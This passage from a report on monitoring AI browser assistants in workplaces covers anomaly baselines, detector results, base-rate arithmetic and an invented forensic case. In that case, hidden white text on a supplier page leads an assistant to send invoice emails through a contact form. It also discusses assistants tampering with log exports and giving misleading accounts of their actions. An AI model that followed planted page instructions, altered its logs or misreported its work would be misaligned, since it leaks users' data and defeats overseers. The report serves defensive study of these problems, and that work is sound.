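A model based only on the current site also leaves out how the session began. A visit to webmail often follows an account page, but it makes little sense in a task that started with a forum summary. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) applies a similar score to the results that tools return to an agent. It calculates the score once from the tool's specification alone and once from the whole task so far, and some anomalies appear only in the second. Longer histories help but require far more data, because most long sequences occur only once.

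### Why assistants are hard to baseline

An assistant will often visit sites that are new to the user, since it might compare paper prices in the morning and research a conference in the afternoon. Even among ordinary employees, first-time events are too common to be useful alone. When Canale tested baselines on real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a simulated attack, alerts for new combinations, such as a user's first connection to a machine, fired 32,000 times a day. An assistant's first use of a permission is probably a better signal than its first visit to a site, because it should happen much less often.

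Updates can also change an assistant's behaviour suddenly. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify models from their clicks and timing, then tested it when the prompt prescribed a fixed browsing procedure. On one set of shopping tasks, its average F1 score fell from 91.7% to 44.3%, although the models had not changed. Retraining on the new behaviour raised the score to 95.5%. A baseline built from the same measurements would probably also need rebuilding after such a change. If Chrome updates every two weeks, a baseline for one version can include at most two weeks of data.

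*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes monitoring methods as immature and lists detecting drift, or change in a system's behaviour over time, as an open problem. It also notes that an AI system can behave differently when given the same input twice. The company can respond by running a fixed set of harmless tasks several times before and after each update. If the features differ by more than they usually vary between runs, the company should rebuild the baseline.

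The third difficulty is that many logs mix human and assistant activity. Suppose a person averages 4 actions a minute with a standard deviation of 2, while the assistant averages 30 with a standard deviation of 5. If each contributes half the records, the combined average is 17 and the standard deviation is about 13.5. A rate of 17 would then be treated as the most normal, although it is very unusual for either. An assistant running at 50 actions a minute is four standard deviations above its own average but only about 2.4 above the combined one, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would miss it. Separate baselines solve this only if the records show whether the person or the assistant acted, and Chrome's exported log events don't include that information.

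### Results on agent traces

Detectors work best on agents that follow a fixed procedure. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built baselines for a clinic assistant and a purchasing assistant, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Their system first checks whether the tool calls have occurred in that order before. It then uses a language model to check whether the details fit, so it should flag a run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

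With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, 96.7% of the system's alerts for the clinic were correct, and it caught 96.3% of abnormal runs. For purchasing, both figures were about 93%. In a company's own security exercise, the system caught 132 of 140 altered sequences in an agent with five fixed stages. A browser assistant has no fixed stages, and two harmless price comparisons may visit different sites in a different order.

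Detection is much harder without the content of each action. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested detectors on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Detectors that received only the tool names, the length of each result and a hash of the inputs reached about 0.64. With the text of the inputs and results, the best detector reached 0.975 but flagged 7% of harmless sessions. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and more varied tools, the same method reached 0.758 and flagged 27% of harmless sessions.

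These detectors learned from labelled attacks, which most companies don't have. The sessions also came from tasks such as managing files and calendars. Still, the detectors' weak performance without content is discouraging for a company that has only network logs. Zavrak's method of linking reads to later writes would also need changes for browsing. The method looks for the opening words of one result in a later input and skips results longer than 1,000 characters, which would exclude most web pages.

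How researchers split their data can make a detector look better than it is. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both training and testing, the detector's score rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because it had learned which tools each task used. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness in detectors that count calls to known tools. A session that uses only new tools produces a row of zeros, so the detector has no information to judge it by. A browser detector that counts visits to known sites would fail in the same way.

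Reading in one place and writing in another is too common in office work to be suspicious without context. Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model mostly on attacks and tested it on 30 agent traces. The model flagged 9 of the 15 malicious traces and 10 of the 15 harmless ones. In one harmless trace, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, which the model wrongly classified as data theft. Fifteen harmless traces are too few for a precise error rate, but an assistant that regularly prepares reports could trigger the same false alarm every day.

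Other tests use artificial anomalies. *TrajAD* (2026) alters correct runs to create faulty ones and reports that general-purpose models struggle to tell them apart. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a small sequence model that scored an F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic tests and took 32 milliseconds. Language-model judges scored up to 0.95 but took more than half a second. The small model is fast enough to check every click, but its accuracy on real browsing is unknown.

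None of these studies used logs from people's own browser assistants. Canale's simulation gives a better idea of the number of alerts, although it doesn't include browser assistants. Behaviour baselines found 56% of the attacks with 317 false positives a day. A sequence model that compared each event with the two before it, much like the site score above, found 58% with 14,000 false positives a day. When Canale allowed only ten false positives a day, the baselines found 7% of attacks and the sequence model 4%.

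### Why most alerts are false

These numbers follow from how rare real attacks are. Let *U* mean that an action is unexpected and *A* that it triggers an alert. The detection rate is P(*A* | *U*), the false-positive rate is P(*A* | not *U*), and the base rate is P(*U*). Precision, P(*U* | *A*), is the share of alerts triggered by unexpected actions.

An action is both unexpected and flagged with probability P(*A* | *U*) × P(*U*). It is both harmless and flagged with probability P(*A* | not *U*) × P(not *U*). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives Bayes' rule:

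P(*U* | *A*) = P(*A* | *U*) P(*U*) / [P(*A* | *U*) P(*U*) + P(*A* | not *U*) P(not *U*)].

Suppose a company's assistants take 200,000 actions a day, two of which are unexpected. Its detector catches 90% of unexpected actions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it produces:

- 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 real alerts
- 199,998 × 0.001 ≈ 200 false alerts

The precision is 1.8/201.8, or about 0.9%. At five minutes each, checking the alerts would take nearly 17 hours a day.

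A better detection rate would barely help, because precision would still be only 1% if the detector caught every unexpected action. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 110,000 for half the alerts to be real. The assumed rate of 0.1% is not especially pessimistic, since Canale's simulation had 317 false positives among 415,000 events, or about 0.08%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about computer security. Its example was a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. The anomaly detectors in the paper's comparison had rates at least ten times higher. The paper also cited research on operators in power stations and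 paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

Published precision figures can mislead for the same reason. According to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, about half the runs in the TraceAegis test were abnormal. The reported figures imply that the system flagged about 3% of normal runs. If only one run in 10,000 were abnormal, the system's precision would fall from 96.7% to about 0.3%.

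Axelsson acknowledged that an impostor using someone's account may affect many more records than a brief attack, which gives a detector more evidence. Hijacked assistants also often take several odd steps, so scoring whole tasks may work better than scoring single actions. If the 200,000 actions belong to 10,000 tasks, a task-level detector with the same error rates would produce about ten false alerts a day and reach 15% precision. But its false-alarm rate per task would have to be as low as the action-level detector's rate per action. If it flags a task whenever any of its 20 actions triggers an alert, it will wrongly flag about 2% of tasks, which again produces close to 200 false alerts a day.

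### Adding a second signal

The company could require a second signal before raising an alert, such as a model classifying the action as inconsistent with the request. Suppose this signal catches 80% of unexpected actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, requiring both signals would catch 72% of unexpected actions (0.9 × 0.8) and flag 1 in 100,000 harmless ones (0.001 × 0.01).

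The company would then get about 1.44 real alerts and two false ones a day, so precision would rise from under 1% to about 42%. It would also miss about 204 unexpected actions a year instead of 73.

The two signals are rarely independent, because one harmless cause can trigger both. For example, if an employee asks the assistant to research a conference for the first time, it may visit new sites, work faster than usual and copy details from one site to another, all of which look abnormal. If the second signal fires on 30% of the first detector's false alerts instead of 1%, about 60 false alerts remain each day and precision falls to roughly 2%.

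A company can measure this overlap before relying on the combination. It could review a day's 200 or so alerts from the first detector and count how many of the false ones also trigger the second. If the two detectors' false alarms were independent, the count would be about two. A count of 60 would mean the second detector adds much less than its own error rate suggests.

Signals with different causes are more likely to be independent. *AgentShield* (2026) plants fake tools and credentials that no legitimate task should use, so a change of task should rarely trigger an alert. It produced no false alarms in 485 normal-use tests with GPT-4o-mini. That is encouraging, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.79%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, or about 1,580 false alerts in 200,000 actions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company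 would need about 300,000 harmless actions without a false alert, which it would collect in two days.

Requiring every signal to fire is also a crude way to combine them. Canale's better method adds up the signals' risk and gives less weight to rules that fire often. A signal's weight is *s*/(1 + *f*/10), where *s* is its original score and *f* is how many times its rule fires each day. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.07 if it fires 100 times. For assistants, this would give first visits to new sites less weight without ignoring them. When the rules also had exceptions for known harmless activity, the method found 63% of attacks with 11 false positives a day.

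The improvement depended partly on knowing the attacks in advance. A related method that also links connected accounts and devices found 97% of attacks of the earlier types, but 30% of attacks of ten types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. A company should therefore test its detector on unexpected actions that were not used in tuning it.

### Limiting alerts to high-impact actions

Another way to raise precision is to alert only on actions that could do serious harm, such as payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. If these make up 2,000 of the 200,000 daily actions and include one of the two unexpected ones, the base rate in this group is 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for all actions.

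| Alert rule | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Precision | Share of all unexpected actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector, all actions | 200 | 1.8 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Both signals, independent | 2 | 1.44 | 42% | 72% |
| Both signals, 30% overlap in false alerts | 60 | 1.44 | 2.3% | 72% |
| First detector, high-impact actions only | 2 | 0.9 | 31% | 45% |
| Both signals, independent, high-impact only | 0.02 | 0.72 | 97% | 36% |

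Restricting alerts to high-impact actions makes the first detector far more precise without assuming independence. By design, the detector then misses the other unexpected action, which is reasonable if that action is ticking a newsletter box but not if it is quietly sending a customer's name in a search. The company therefore needs to count cross-site transfers of sensitive data as high-impact, and its software has to recognise them.

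The false-positive rate may also be higher in this group, because payments and permission changes are unusual in themselves. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, the first detector would produce about 20 false alerts a day and its precision would fall to about 4%. The company should measure the rate separately for these actions. It should also keep the other 198,000 actions in the log, because an investigator may need them to explain an alert.

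## Joining the records to investigate one case

The following case is invented. On 1 December 2026, an office manager has a supplier's delivery page open in managed Chrome and asks an AI assistant extension to "summarise this page". Within two minutes, the assistant opens the manager's signed-in webmail, reads a thread about an unpaid invoice, and submits a long text through a contact form on the supplier's site. A detection rule raises an alert, and a security analyst has to work out what happened.

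### The timeline and its keys

The analyst starts with one line from each log, with the times corrected to UTC:

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 08:55:30 | Device | Manager starts Chrome on laptop-17, with no remote-debugging switch |
| 09:02:11 | Identity provider | manager@example.org signs in to webmail from laptop-17 |
| 10:14:02 | Assistant | Task t-0107: "Summarise this page", on shop.example.com |
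| 10:14:41 | Browser | manager@example.org on laptop-17 opens mail.example.org |
| 10:14:58 | Webmail | manager@example.org opens the thread "Invoice 8841" |
| 10:15:40 | Network | laptop-17 sends 3.9 kB to shop.example.com |
| 10:15:40 | Supplier's site | Account office-881 submits the contact form, 2,846 characters |

The assistant's log also lists the steps it took within the task:

```
10:14:05  read_page  tab 31  shop.example.com/delivery
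10:14:40  open_tab   tab 32  mail.example.org
10:14:57  click      tab 32  "Invoice 8841"
10:15:02  read_page  tab 32  mail.example.org
10:15:36  type       tab 31  "Your message", 2,846 characters
10:15:39  click      tab 31  "Send"    approval: automatic
```

No single key joins all seven logs, so the analyst has to combine several:

| Key | Where it appears | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User | Assistant, browser, identity provider, webmail | Supplier has only "office-881", which several people may share |
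| Device | Browser, device, identity provider, network | Network log may hold only an address that moves between laptops |
| Task and tab | Assistant | Chrome's exported events have neither, so the analyst matches page addresses |
| Time window | All | Clocks differ |
| Length or keyed hash of the text | Assistant, supplier's site | Changes if the form trims or reformats the text |

Some products already supply good keys for joining their own part of the record. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a live event stream, available on Team and Enterprise plans, that uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting telemetry. Every event that follows from one prompt carries the same `prompt.id`, and the stream records whether the user approved each tool call, rejected it, or had already given permission. Anthropic advises sorting a session's events by timestamp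 and using the sequence number only to break ties. The sequence restarts when a paused session resumes, so sorting by it alone can mix events from before and after the pause.

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* lists Claude in Chrome among the products whose transcripts the Compliance API covers for Enterprise customers. This resolves much of the doubt about coverage left by the shorter list in the company's help pages.

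Analysts also need to account for different time formats. A sample Chrome event published by Google gives the time in Unix seconds, counted from the start of 1970, so the webmail visit would appear as 1796120081. The Admin console displays Google's log times in the viewer's time zone, so an analyst in Berlin would see the visit at 11:14:41.

### A rule that joins a read to a write

The alert came from a rule like this one:

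```
SENSITIVE = webmail, payroll, customer database
WINDOW    = 5 minutes
SLACK     = 5 seconds     # clock error left after correction

for each form submission W of 500 characters or more:

    if W has a task ID:
        reads = pages read earlier in the same task
    else:
        reads = pages opened by the same user on the same device
                between W.time - WINDOW and W.time + SLACK

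    for each R in reads:
        if R.site is in SENSITIVE and R.site differs from W.site:
            if the user's request is missing:
                send R and W for review
            else if the request does not call for both R and W:
                raise an alert
```

Here W is the contact form and R is the webmail thread, and a request for a summary requires neither. The slack matters when the two records come from different clocks, because a read stamped three seconds after a write may have happened before it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an unknown agent to its owner through its provider's logs. Its method also searches a window on both sides of the recorded time, to allow for queuing, batching and clock differences.

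The 500-character threshold keeps ordinary searches and sign-ins out of the queue, but it would miss a stolen one-time code. If the request is missing, the rule will also flag a manager who spends the morning reading invoices and writing to suppliers. A read followed by a write does not prove that text moved between them, so the analyst asks the supplier for the submitted message and compares it with the email thread. The message contains the invoice number, the amount owed and two complete sentences from the manager's emails, which confirms the transfer.

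### Wish, overreach or injection

The analyst reads the whole conversation, because a later message such as "and chase them about the invoice" would have made both steps part of the request, but finds no such message. The assistant's log lists the approval as automatic. The submission was unexpected because nobody asked for it or agreed to it, and the manager did not know about it.

To find the cause, the analyst opens the stored copy of the page. It has a paragraph below the delivery terms, in white text on a white background, with instructions for AI assistants to confirm open invoices by pasting the latest correspondence into the contact form. The assistant's later steps match those instructions in order, and the manager did not mention an invoice or a form in the request, so prompt injection is by far the best explanation.

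| Evidence | User's wish | Overreach | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Mentions the invoice or a message to the supplier | Asks only for a summary | Asks only for a summary |
| Page text that the model received | Delivery terms | Delivery terms | Instruction that matches the later steps |
| Repeat runs without the suspect text | Steps recur | Steps may recur | Steps should stop |

The page would be harder to judge if the text had been visible and had read, "Customers with open invoices can confirm the balance here." That is an honest notice for people, and an assistant that obeyed it would have mistaken page text for an instruction even though nobody was attacking it. The analyst should then record that the page prompted the action and that there was no sign of malice, instead of forcing the case into one category.

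Published classifications don't fully solve this. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on disk. They sort actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those that are indeterminate. They have no separate category for actions instructed by a web page. US agencies' October guidance on agent incidents counts actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An incident report that labels an action only as "uninstructed" could therefore be read as ruling out prompt injection.

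Repeating the task can strengthen the finding if the analyst uses a test account and runs it many times. Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically across runs, even when they fixed everything they could control. Given the same request for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file. If the assistant never opens webmail in 20 runs without the hidden paragraph, the true rate at which it does so without the paragraph could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. A clear difference between runs with and without the paragraph is more persuasive than either set alone.

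The destination is a contact form that goes to the supplier's staff, so whoever planted the text presumably expected to read the staff's messages. The attacker could be an employee or somebody who has broken into the supplier's systems. The analyst should warn the supplier by phone, using a number from an old contract, rather than through the form.

### The same case with a log missing

Without the assistant's log, the analyst can't conclude that the action was unexpected. The other records still show that somebody using the manager's accounts read the invoice thread and sent the supplier a message quoting it, but a manager chasing a payment would leave much the same records. The speed is some evidence that the assistant wrote the message, because at most 42 seconds passed between opening the thread and submitting 2,846 characters. That is about 68 characters a second, far too fast for typing.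 But the manager could have pasted a message prepared earlier, and Chrome logs a paste only if it matches a rule.

If the supplier had recorded mouse and typing events at the time, it might recognise an assistant from the fingerprints that Kang and colleagues describe. The analyst would still not have the request or the page text, and so could not tell whether the assistant was carrying out a delegated task, overreaching or following an injected instruction. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised the more general problem that network, device and identity monitoring may not capture prompt injection.

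If the browser's records are missing instead, the analyst still has the request, the page text and the list of steps, and the webmail and supplier logs confirm the two most important steps. The cause is still clear, but the analyst can no longer conclude that the assistant opened no other site. In the full version of the case, Chrome's history for those 98 seconds lists only pages on the supplier's site and the webmail. Without that history, a redirect to a third site could have gone unnoticed, since an assistant's log may omit events that never reached the model. The network log lists every host the laptop contacted, but one unwanted page visit would be hard to pick out among the background connections of a dozen open tabs.

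### Clocks

The supplier's server clock is 50 seconds slow, so its original entry for the form reads 10:14:50, eight seconds before the manager's account opened the invoice thread. An analyst who relied on that time would wrongly conclude that the message could not have contained anything from the thread.

The analyst can detect the error from the network log, which records the same submission at 10:15:40 on the company's own clock. Without a network log, the analyst could request a page from the supplier and compare the response's `Date` header, which usually comes from the server's clock, with a reliable time source. This gives the current offset, which may differ from the offset on the day of the event.

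A company can at least keep its own clocks accurate. The White House budget office memo *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) requires US federal agencies to synchronise theirs to a traceable source. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, then published a logging architecture in August that private companies can also use. Even a fully connected log can be useless in an investigation if it has unreliable timestamps, arrives late or keeps only summaries, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026).

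### Records that the assistant could alter

Anthropic says the software that exports local Cowork events runs on the user's device by default. An assistant confined to web pages should not be able to interfere with it, but one that can also run commands or edit files on the device might stop the export or change its settings, either by mistake or because an attacker told it to. A gap in the exported events is therefore worth investigating.

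The best check is a copy that the assistant can't reach. Anthropic hosts the transcripts it provides through its Compliance API on its own servers, so the analyst can compare them with the events exported from the device. For OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert treat a tool call as a possible sign of tampering if it appears in the runtime log but not in the session transcript. The webmail and supplier logs are a further check because those services write them independently.

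Hashing can protect a log after the company has collected it. In a hash chain, the software calculates a value for each record *r*ᵢ from that record and the previous value:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

Changing or removing one record changes every later hash value, so investigators can detect the edit by checking against a copy of the latest value kept elsewhere. This check cannot detect a record that was already false when it arrived. Vought's maturity model requires regular hashing at its third level and adds a requirement for two approvals before anyone disposes of old logs at its fourth.

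Users can also delete evidence, often without meaning to hide anything. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*, deleting a chat in Claude also deletes its messages and files, and the Compliance API keeps only an unnamed entry with the deletion time. The analyst should therefore export everything before asking the manager about the case or resetting the assistant. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, similarly recommends making forensic copies before containment.

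### The assistant's own account

In the invented case, the assistant ends with an accurate summary of the delivery terms and does not mention the email or the form. If the analyst asked why it sent the message, it might reply that the manager wanted the invoice settled. The analyst would need to check that claim against the conversation, in which the manager expresses no such wish.

The tool calls in the assistant's log should carry more weight than the model's explanations. The software around the model records tool calls as it executes them, so the entry for the "Send" click is fairly strong evidence that the software attempted the click. The model writes the explanations, and Gruber and Hilgert note that these often omit the cues that shaped its answers. They also note that providers increasingly encrypt a model's reasoning and release only summaries. The full input to the model may be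 missing too. OpenClaw does not store it, and the memory files that contributed to it may have changed by the time anyone looks.

Analysts increasingly use AI to read logs, and the hidden instruction still in the stored supplier page could mislead those tools too. CoSAI suggests running them in isolated environments. Help Net Security reports that CISA, in its architecture, treats AI output as derived data and asks agencies to preserve its link to the original record so that a person can challenge the result.

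### How long to keep the records

Incidents are often discovered so late that short log retention can leave investigators without the evidence they need. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, compares three incidents from 2026 with a typical 90-day retention period. The false Philadelphia tip went undetected for 72 days, which would have left 18 days to collect evidence. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, which would have left six days. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May, and by then the logs would have been gone for a month.

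These incidents happened at AI developers rather than during ordinary office tasks, and three cases are too few to establish a typical delay. But they probably understate the problem, because the list excludes incidents that nobody has discovered.

Vought's memo requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. That would have covered all three, and it is a sensible starting point for a company's basic event records. Each source's retention period needs checking separately, because the shortest one can leave a gap in the joined records. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve a local session*, a session becomes unavailable once all its model calls have passed the retention limit. Anthropic also says that transcripts of sessions on employees' machines exist only for periods when the Compliance API was on. Records that were not collected before an incident will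 not exist afterwards, according to a slide that Amazon Web Services (2026) presented at the NIST workshop.

### What the logs reveal about the manager

Keeping everything for a year would solve the retention problem but greatly reduce employees' privacy. The manager's request was trivial, but the stored copy of the webmail page could include the subject lines of other messages, perhaps from a doctor or a union representative. The thread also contains messages from the supplier's staff, who never agreed to be monitored. Participants in the NIST workshop identified this tension between keeping prompts and tool records and protecting the information in them, according to MeriTalk. NIST plans to examine its logging guidance but has set no deadline.

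In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all of these records. The employer needs a legal basis, which is usually its legitimate interest in security rather than consent, because employees can rarely refuse freely. It must tell employees what it collects, why, and for how long, and may keep no more than that purpose requires. Employees can ask for a copy of their data. If the monitoring is likely to pose high risks, the employer must assess them before it starts. EU data-protection authorities give systematic monitoring of employees' internet activity as an example. Member states can add further rules. In Germany, for instance, an employer with a works council needs its agreement to use technical systems that can monitor staff behaviour.

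The European Court of Human Rights is separate from the EU, but its judgments bind EU member states. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), it considered the case of an employer that had read private messages an employee sent from a work account. The court found that Romania had failed to protect the employee's privacy, partly because Romanian courts had not established whether he had been warned about the nature and extent of the monitoring. A general notice that "internet use may be monitored" would be a weak basis for storing screenshots of someone's inbox.

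New York's law is much narrower. Section 52-c of the state's Civil Rights Law requires private employers that monitor email or internet use to give new employees written notice, obtain their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first offence, rising to $3,000 for a third and each later one. The section does not limit how much an employer collects or how long it keeps the data. It exempts processes that manage the type or volume of traffic solely to maintain or protect a system and do not target an individual. A company should not rely on that exemption for an inquiry into one manager's session.

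A company can meet the stricter EU rules more easily by opening the records in stages:

| Stage | What the analyst can open | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Times, sites, task IDs, text lengths | None; the rule runs automatically |
| Review | Request, tool calls and approvals for one task | An alert |
| Investigation | Page copies and message text for the relevant minutes | A second person's approval and a recorded reason |

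In the invented case, the first stage alone would show that a task read webmail and then sent 2,846 characters to another site. The rule could not read the manager's request, so it would have to send the task for review instead of raising a full alert. The second stage would show that the manager asked only for a summary, and the third would reveal the hidden paragraph. Access should expire after a few hours, and the system should log each use.

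Products do not always separate the data this neatly. Current versions of Claude Desktop export prompt text, responses and tool inputs only if an administrator turns this on. But Anthropic warns that the events still include the user's email address and the paths of connected folders, and that an error message may repeat part of a request. Content capture also does not work for sessions started on the web or in the mobile app, so a company should test what the Chrome side panel sends before planning its stages around that data.

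The software can reduce exposure further by replacing names and invoice numbers with keyed hashes, which the analyst can still match between the thread and the form. It should also keep an untouched copy under the third stage's controls, because a filter that removes invisible text or unusual formatting could also remove the planted instruction. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends treating these logs as archives of sensitive data, with strict access and limited retention. A company might reasonably keep the first stage's records for a year and page copies for four to six months, and extend the period only for tasks under investigation.

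## How this monitoring fits the Detect function of NIST CSF 2.0

A company that can investigate one case well, such as the hypothetical invoice transfer, may still have gaps elsewhere in its monitoring. It can use the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 to look for them. The framework lists outcomes and lets each organisation choose its own tools and methods (NIST, 2024). Adoption is voluntary unless a government requires it. The outcomes apply to AI systems as well as older technology, so they cover browser assistants.

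The framework has six Functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each Function contains categories of numbered outcomes. DE.CM-01, for example, is the first outcome in Detect's Continuous Monitoring category. The numbers have gaps because NIST moved some outcomes when it revised version 1.1.

### The eleven Detect outcomes

Five outcomes belong to Continuous Monitoring, which means watching systems and people for signs of possible harm. The other six belong to Adverse Event Analysis, which means analyzing those signs and deciding whether to declare an incident.

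| Outcome | Record or method for browser assistants | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DE.CM-01: monitor networks | DNS and firewall logs; decrypting proxy | Encrypted content; a cloud browser's connection to the site |
| DE.CM-02: monitor the physical environment | Door-badge records, which may show that the user had left | Who or what clicked |
| DE.CM-03: monitor staff activity and technology use | Prompts and approvals; Chrome log events; sign-in logs | Personal devices and accounts |
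| DE.CM-06: monitor outside service providers | Provider's export of tool calls; receiving site's audit log, if shared | Products with no confirmed export; vetoes by the provider's own checks |
| DE.CM-09: monitor hardware, software and data | Process logs; extension telemetry; data-loss-prevention rules; page classifiers | Most typing and clicking in Chrome's exported logs |
| DE.AE-02: analyse possible adverse events | Comparison of the action with the request; repeat runs | Missing or ambiguous requests |
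| DE.AE-03: correlate several sources | Rule that joins a read on one site to a write on another | No task ID shared by all logs; inaccurate clocks |
| DE.AE-04: understand impact and scope | Provenance labels; planted markers; confirmation from the receiving site | Summaries; what the recipient did with the data |
| DE.AE-06: inform authorised staff and tools | Staged access to prompts and page copies | Evidence that only the provider holds |
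| DE.AE-07: add threat intelligence and context | Known planted instructions and hostile sites; changes in product behaviour | Reworded instructions; mistakes that involve no attacker |
| DE.AE-08: declare incidents that meet set criteria | Written criteria, such as any unrequested transfer of customer data | Cases in which nobody can establish what the user asked for |

An assistant can fall under three monitoring outcomes at once. When the office manager asks Claude in Chrome to reorder paper, the request is technology use by staff (DE.CM-03), an outside provider runs the model (DE.CM-06), and the extension runs on a company laptop (DE.CM-09). In a large company, different teams may handle insider risk, suppliers and device security. Each could report its own outcome as covered even if nobody collected the assistant's tool calls, so one person should be responsible for the complete record.

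Threat intelligence helps much more with prompt injection than with overreach. Security firms can share the wording of planted instructions, the pages that host them and the addresses that receive stolen data. When an assistant buys paper after being asked only to compare prices, there may be no attacker involved, so a list of known faults in that version of the product is more useful context.

### What lies outside Detect

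Detect depends on work that NIST places in other Functions. For example, PR.PS-04, part of Protect, covers generating log records and making them available for monitoring. If a company cannot export its assistant's tool calls, a better detector will still not have those records to analyze.

Logging also needs to be tested after it is switched on. Help Net Security reports that CISA's August 2026 logging architecture includes a checklist for testing whether logs work in practice. One check is whether staff would notice if logging degraded, which matters for assistants because a product update can change what they record without causing an error. CISA also warns against making a SIEM system's processed data the only lasting copy of an event. For example, if the SIEM system shortened long prompts to save space, it could cut off the sentence in which the manager asked for the order.

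A company needs inventories of its software (ID.AM-02), its suppliers' services (ID.AM-04) and its important data (ID.AM-07) to know which assistants to monitor and what they might disclose. These inventories belong to Asset Management (ID.AM), a category in the Identify function.

ID.AM-03 concerns authorised network communication and data flows. An ordinary network map is too coarse for this purpose. It would show that a laptop may connect to both the customer database and the supplier, but not whether customer data may move from one to the other. A more useful inventory would list flows between sites:

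```
docs.example.org  -> crm.example.net    allowed
crm.example.net   -> shop.example.com   forbidden
mail.example.org  -> any other site     only if the request calls for it
```

Provenance labels could enforce the first two lines. The third also needs a check against the user's request.

Blocking belongs to the Protect Function, which includes limiting permissions (PR.AA-05), preventing unauthorised software (PR.PS-05) and protecting data in use (PR.DS-10). A data-loss-prevention rule contributes to Detect when it logs a paste and to Protect when it stops one. A company should report detection and prevention separately, because it may be able to record a transfer that it cannot prevent.

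The Respond function begins once the company declares an incident. It includes finding the root cause (RS.AN-03), preserving evidence (RS.AN-07) and containing the damage (RS.MI-01). Some root-cause work will happen during Detect, because the analyst may need to know whether an assistant exceeded its task or followed planted instructions before deciding whether the event meets the incident criteria. Containment may also include cancelling a task that is still running in a cloud browser.

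An organisation can obtain some of the missing records through its purchasing contracts. GV.SC-05, part of the Govern function, covers security requirements in contracts with suppliers. Under it, a customer can require an export of tool calls and approvals before it allows an assistant. The legal obligations covered by GV.OC-03, including privacy, limit how much of this data the customer should collect.

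### The draft Cyber AI Profile

A Community Profile applies the framework to a particular sector or technology and sets priorities among its outcomes. NIST released a preliminary draft of one for AI in December 2025. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide the subject into three areas. Secure is about protecting an organisation's AI systems, Defend is about using AI for cyber defence, and Thwart is about resisting attackers who use AI. The draft proposes a priority for each outcome in each area, from 1 (highest) to 3:

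| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE.CM-01: networks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DE.CM-02: physical environment | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| DE.CM-03: staff and technology use | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| DE.CM-06: outside providers | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DE.CM-09: hardware, software and data | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DE.AE-02: analysis | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DE.AE-03: correlation | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| DE.AE-04: impact and scope | 3 | 1 | 2 |
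| DE.AE-06: informing staff and tools | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DE.AE-07: threat intelligence | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DE.AE-08: declaring incidents | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The Secure column is the most relevant to a company monitoring its employees' assistants. Megas and colleagues say only that standard cybersecurity practices apply to the five analysis outcomes with a priority of 3 in that column.

That seems too low for correlation, because the usual keys of user, device and time cannot separate the manager's actions from the assistant's. Declaring an incident also requires a record of what the user asked for, which ordinary criteria rarely mention.

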